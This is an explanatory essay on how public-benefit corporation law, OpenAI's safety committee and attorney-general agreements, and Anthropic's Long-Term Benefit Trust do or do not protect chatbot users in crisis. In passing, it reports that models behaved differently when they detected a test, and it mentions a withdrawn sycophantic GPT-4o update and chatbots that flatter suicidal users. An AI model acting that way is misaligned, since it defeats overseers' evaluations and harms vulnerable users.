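OpenAI and Anthropic are both *public-benefit corporations* (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Directors of an ordinary corporation can also look after users, but they need a reason connected to the value of the shares. A PBC's directors can put users' welfare ahead of profit, for example by making a chatbot safer even if shareholders never recover the cost, but it is much less clear that anyone can make them do so.

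### What Delaware requires of directors

Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, which introduced public-benefit corporations (PBCs) in 2013. Nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs have listed their shares or plan to soon, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*. The rules, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, are only a few pages long.

Section 362 requires the company's charter to name at least one specific public benefit, defined broadly as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people or communities other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. Anthropic's stated benefit, to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", is so broad that it gives little guidance about a single dissatisfied subscriber.

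Section 365 contains the balancing duty. If the company in the test case were a PBC, the user would be in the second group, people "materially affected by the corporation's conduct", so the directors would have to consider the user's interests. But the statute does not specify how much weight those interests get. The late-night question kept 10,000 subscribers from cancelling and brought in $200,000 a month. A board could drop the feature to protect users' sleep or keep it for the revenue, and either way claim to have balanced the three interests.

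A court would rarely choose between them. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested, and is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is met if at least one sensible person would approve the decision. Directors who read a survey of users' loneliness alongside the cancellation figures, and then kept the feature, would almost certainly satisfy the duty. Directors who never asked how users were faring would be more open to challenge because their decision was less informed, which gives boards a modest reason to ask.

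Directors who fail to balance interests properly will seldom owe damages. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a failure to balance can count as disloyalty or bad faith only if the director had a conflict of interest or the charter says so. Owning the company's shares is not by itself a conflict. A company that wanted to be held to its purpose could write that stricter rule into its charter.

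Under the same section, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person benefits from the company's purpose or is affected by its conduct. Directors must weigh the user's interests, but the user cannot sue them for weighing those interests badly. The user's family could still sue the company for negligence, just as they could sue an ordinary corporation.

Section 366 requires a report at least every two years on how well the company has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them, then assesses its own success. Only shareholders must receive the report, though the company's charter or bylaws may require it to publish the report or have an outsider certify its performance. In the test case, the user could sign up, confide in the chatbot for eight weeks and come to harm between one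 report and the next.

### How much stock a lawsuit requires

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and Section 367 requires them to own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

Anthropic shows how much difference a listing makes. It sold shares to the public at $83 each and began trading on 19 November 2026. It ended that day worth about $1.75 trillion, which made a 2% stake worth about $35 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the share price fell the next day to $88.91, still above the offer price. A shareholder's stake is valued at the price on the day the lawsuit begins.

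| Anthropic's share price | Value of 2% of the company | Shares worth $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer price) | about $30 billion | about 24,100 |
| about $97 (close on 19 November) | about $35 billion | about 20,600 |
| $88.91 (close on 20 November) | about $32 billion | about 22,500 |

Before the listing, only a few very large investors could have met the test. Now a pension fund can, and so could a thousand customers together if each bought 25 shares at the offer price, spending about $2,075 per person. OpenAI has not listed its shares. When it became a PBC in October 2025, its nonprofit parent's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, so 2% of the company was worth about $10 billion. If OpenAI goes public, its minimum will also drop to $2 million.

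The test-case user pays $20 a month and presumably does not own $2 million in shares, but owning them would not help much. Shareholders would usually have to bring such a case as a *derivative suit*, a claim on the company's behalf, and any money they won would go to the company. They would need to have owned shares when the board made the decision they object to, and to show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person would have agreed with them. A court order changing the board's decision might protect later users but would not compensate this one.

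Shareholders with smaller stakes have other tools, which also work against ordinary corporations. A shareholder with grounds to suspect mismanagement can ask to inspect minutes and other board papers, which might reveal whether directors ever discussed suicidal users. Shareholders can also sue directors who make no real effort to monitor a danger central to the business. In 2019 Delaware's highest court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had spread a listeria infection that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no system for hearing about food safety. The directors of a chatbot company who received no reports on users in crisis might face a similar claim. But shareholders normally bring these suits after a disaster has cost the company money, and the recovery again goes to the company.

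### The first ruling on a PBC's directors

Thirteen years passed before a Delaware court applied the balancing test to the sale of control of a PBC. The company was MPower Financing, which lends to international students. Two of its lenders offered it $20 million it urgently needed and converted its debts to them into shares, which raised their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, according to *Delaware Chancery* (2026). Other shareholders sued. They accepted that the committee of directors that evaluated the deal was independent but argued that it had failed in its duties.

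Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek the best price reasonably available. On 29 July 2026, the Court of Chancery held in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* that directors of a public-benefit corporation have no such duty. They must balance the price against the company's other obligations, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) explains. The court permanently dismissed the case because the shareholders could not overcome the statute's protection for directors' judgment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026).

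The ruling helps directors who want to spend money on safety. A shareholder who complained that a crisis safeguard had driven away paying customers would have a very weak case. But a board that informed itself properly and then favoured revenue could rely on the same provision against a shareholder who wanted more safety. The shareholders in *Drakes Landing* wanted a better deal for themselves, so the case is not an example of anyone forcing a board to pursue its public benefit.

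People who feel misled by a PBC's promises have better prospects under consumer law. In 2021 customers sued Vital Farms, an egg producer and PBC, over its advertising about the treatment of its hens. They did not need to own shares because their claim was about what the company had told buyers.

### Other states and countries

Many other states have based their laws on model *benefit corporation* legislation, which is stricter than Delaware's law in several respects.

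| | Delaware | Model legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | At least one specific public benefit | A positive effect on society and the environment as a whole; specific benefits are optional |
| Customers | Protected only as people the company affects | Named among the interests directors must consider |
| Report | To shareholders, at least every two years | To shareholders and the public, every year |
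| Outside standard for the report | Optional | Required, but without an audit |
| Who can sue over the purpose | Shareholders with 2%, or $2 million in shares if the company is listed | The company, its directors, shareholders with 2%, and anyone else the company's charter or bylaws name |
| Damages for neglecting the purpose | Rare | Excluded |

The model law lets a company name additional enforcers, which is its most useful feature for chatbot users. A developer could give a suicide-prevention charity or an association of its users the right to sue it. The charity could then seek a court order before anyone was hurt, without buying a share. But the developer would have to volunteer for this, and its investors would probably object.

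Stricter legal requirements have not always changed companies' behaviour. In 2015 the law professor J. Haskell Murray checked a sample of early benefit corporations and found that fewer than one in ten had published the report the law required. Many were tiny businesses that may not have known about the rule, so a company with a large legal department would probably do better. Few states penalise a missing report. Minnesota revokes the benefit status of a company that does not file one, but unlike losing a licence, this does not stop the company from trading.

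France lets more people go to court over a company's purpose. An independent body must check periodically whether a company that calls itself a *société à mission* is pursuing its stated mission. If it is not, any interested person can ask a court to make it stop using the label. A distressed user might qualify, although removing the label would do little for them. In Britain, a public regulator supervises *community interest companies* and can remove their directors. But the law also caps these companies' dividends, which makes the form unattractive to a developer that needs billions from investors.

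### Leaving the form

A company can also give up its public purpose. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation in March 2023. It had dropped that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for putting profit ahead of its mission. The change became widely known only in August 2025. Musk's SpaceX has since absorbed xAI.

Until 2020, a Delaware company needed the approval of two-thirds of its voting stock to become a PBC or to stop being one (Delaware Code, *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights*, 2019). The legislature removed both requirements that year, mainly to encourage companies to adopt the form. Now the board can propose the change and a simple majority of the votes can approve it, unless the charter requires more. Even a high threshold offers little protection where one person controls most of the stock.

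Users have no vote on whether a developer remains a public-benefit corporation. Someone who chose a chatbot partly because its developer was one could find, after weeks of confiding in it, that the directors no longer had to consider users' interests.

### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI's purpose has stronger backing than the statute provides because OpenAI began as a charity. It was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that *artificial general intelligence*, roughly AI that can match people at most work, benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit later set up and controlled a commercial subsidiary. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to let the business run itself as a PBC while the nonprofit gave money to causes such as health care and education.

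State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of California and Delaware not to object to its recapitalization. They agreed in October 2025 in return for 20 commitments. The most important one for users is that the PBC's directors must consider *only* the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests (list accompanying Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). On other issues, they balance shareholders' financial interests against other considerations, as the directors of any PBC do.

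The nonprofit also kept a Safety and Security Committee, which can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors.

The attorneys general can enforce all this. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are everyone. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the PBC's senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general's staff at least quarterly, and members of a committee of the nonprofit's board twice a year. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the nonprofit's rights and pay for experts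 to help the attorneys general evaluate it. An official could therefore learn of a problem and intervene before it injured anyone, which shareholders and bereaved families can rarely do.

Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, considers the final structure much better than that plan but weaker than the old structure. Almost all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they are expected to supervise themselves. The agreements require annual training on their separate duties, but this is a weak safeguard. Shareholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, so they might remove a director who gave the mission more priority than they wanted.

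The nonprofit owns 26% of the PBC and has a right to more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaign worries that this financial interest could make the safety committee reluctant to delay a model, which a fiduciary lawyer would call a conflict of interest.

### What the safety committee has done

The best public evidence about the committee comes from *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's suit against OpenAI, which he had co-founded and helped to fund. Kolter testified at the trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up a release many other times. He also testified that nobody had resisted. The restructuring agreements were still in force in September 2026, after the trial.

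Two formal delays show that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. But Kolter does not say which models were delayed, for how long or why. A delay over a model's hacking ability would be little evidence of how the committee would treat a model that flattered suicidal users.

A serious security incident in July 2026, involving models that OpenAI was testing, raised doubts about how much the committee knows. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help supervise the PBC, although it had hired people to make grants. The committee's members are part-time directors, who can hardly examine models used by hundreds of millions of people unless OpenAI's employees tell them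 where to look.

The campaign also reported missed or slow steps. Kolter was the only director who served on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and the agreements gave OpenAI a year to add a second. After ten months it had not named one. It had added two people to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The nonprofit also had no chief executive.

Under the agreements, the PBC must publish a report every year on its progress towards the mission. The first was due around the anniversary of the restructuring, in late October 2026. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain when the committee has used its powers, what staff and money it has, and how it learns of incidents. For users who seek emotional support, the report would also need to cover how often ChatGPT fails people in crisis and how the committee responded when it found out.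 A general account of AI's benefits would not help an attorney general decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

### Whether "safety" includes users' mental health

The rule against considering profit applies only to "safety and security issues", so it covers a suicidal user's conversation only if that conversation counts as one. The definition is partly circular. According to Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement, the term includes everything the committee's members do and decide. The committee's powers must match its practice before the restructuring, which an unpublished document from September 2024 apparently describes. In September 2026 the campaign noted that OpenAI still had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

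There are good reasons to read "safety" broadly. In September 2025, while reviewing the restructuring, the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to ChatGPT, including Adam Raine's, so they presumably saw such deaths as a safety matter. OpenAI's standard safety tests already cover mental health emergencies. After withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update, the company also promised that its safety review would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch.

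The *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's procedure for deciding when a model is safe to release, gives some support to a narrower reading, in which the committee's authority covers only catastrophic risks. Its thresholds concern dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research, so a chatbot that comforts people badly would cross none of them. But the thresholds do not limit the committee's authority to catastrophic risks, because the committee can halt a release that they permit.

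The broad reading is more convincing for decisions about how a model answers someone in crisis than for ordinary product features that affect users' health gradually. Suppose OpenAI tested the late-night question. If the company treated it as an experiment in keeping subscribers, it might never reach the committee, and the directors could count the $200,000 in its favour. The directors could not count that money if someone classified the question as a safety issue. Employees who work on growth may be the first to classify it, and they have a reason to call it a subscriber experiment.

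An attorney general could challenge that choice, but a user could not, because the agreements are between OpenAI and the two states. A user who believes OpenAI has broken them can write to the attorney general's office, which may not act. In 2025 Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, said that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", but it has many other responsibilities, and OpenAI's commitments cover subjects ranging from hacking to the use of charitable money.

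The two states had leverage over OpenAI because it had been a charity and wanted to restructure. The company in the test case would face even less supervision. It has always been a business, so no attorney general would have charitable assets to protect, though officials could still sue it under consumer law.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic was a business from the start, and recognised early that being a public-benefit corporation would not be enough. The company concedes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders" or give them the public's incentives. It therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents the trust and its special class of shares as the company's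 main innovation.

The listing left the trust in place but added another centre of power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale of shares, describes a structure in which three groups have different voting rights.

| Holder | What it controls | Financial stake attached |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (one Class T share) | Election and removal of a majority of directors | None |
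| Company owned by the seven co-founders (one Class F share) | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| Public shareholders (Class A) | The remaining 49.9% of general votes | Full |

The trust has five trustee seats, and the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Four seats were filled in October 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs a global health charity. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trust's share has no expiry date, but the founders' share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days.

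Public shareholders cannot win a vote if the founders vote together against them, and they cannot remove the trust's directors. This protects the directors from shareholders who want faster growth. In *Berkeley Law professor*, Gadinis (2026) sets out the argument that a board chosen this way could put the public first and wait out a fall in the share price. Under Section 367, shareholders with $2 million in stock can still take the directors to court.

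Investors can pressure a company without outvoting its other shareholders. Zinner points out that several of Anthropic's suppliers bought shares in the offering, and that Google's purchase reduced how much more financing Anthropic can ask it for, from $20 billion to $10 billion. A company that expects to need more money has a reason to keep its investors happy. Critics quoted in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) expect the listing to test Anthropic's commitment to safety.

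The trust's power is also limited. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes from the filing that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees can advise the company and replace directors who ignore them, but they cannot order it to withdraw a feature. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also interprets the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees may care a good deal about safety, and many joined for that reason, but many also own stock and so have a financial interest in the company.

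A trust that chooses most of a company's directors can lose its majority if it leaves a seat empty. Before the listing, Anthropic's trust chose four of the company's seven directors, but one of them resigned in May 2026 and the trust had not replaced him by early October, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie, so the trust lacked its intended majority for about five months.

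It is also unclear who could hold the trustees accountable. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. When loops wrote, the trust agreement was not public, so outsiders could not check how shareholders might change or dissolve the trust. Because the trust serves a purpose and has no named beneficiaries, a Claude user could not sue the trustees as the beneficiary of a family trust could.

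Gadinis thinks Anthropic is strong on making rules and explaining its decisions but weakest on monitoring, because people inside a failing company tend to hide the failure. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that its monitoring does not cover every deployment. The company is working to bring in an outside evaluator. Whether that helps people like the test-case user depends on what the evaluator measures, since one who looked only for catastrophic risks could approve a model that gradually isolates lonely people.

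Anthropic looks for trustees who know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, which suits a body created to make decisions with consequences far beyond the company. None of the four trustees is a mental health clinician, but they could hire one to advise them or choose a director who is one. Nothing in the trust's purpose prevents them from treating the welfare of distressed users as part of humanity's long-term benefit.

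Suppose the company in the test case had a trust like this, and its engineers found in the third week that the late-night question was making some users lonelier. If executives kept the feature to protect renewals, the trustees could replace the directors who supported them, five weeks before the user's last message and without waiting for an injury or a lawsuit. But the trustees would first have to learn of the finding, perhaps from an engineer willing to bypass the executives. If they learned of it and did nothing, the user could not force them to act.
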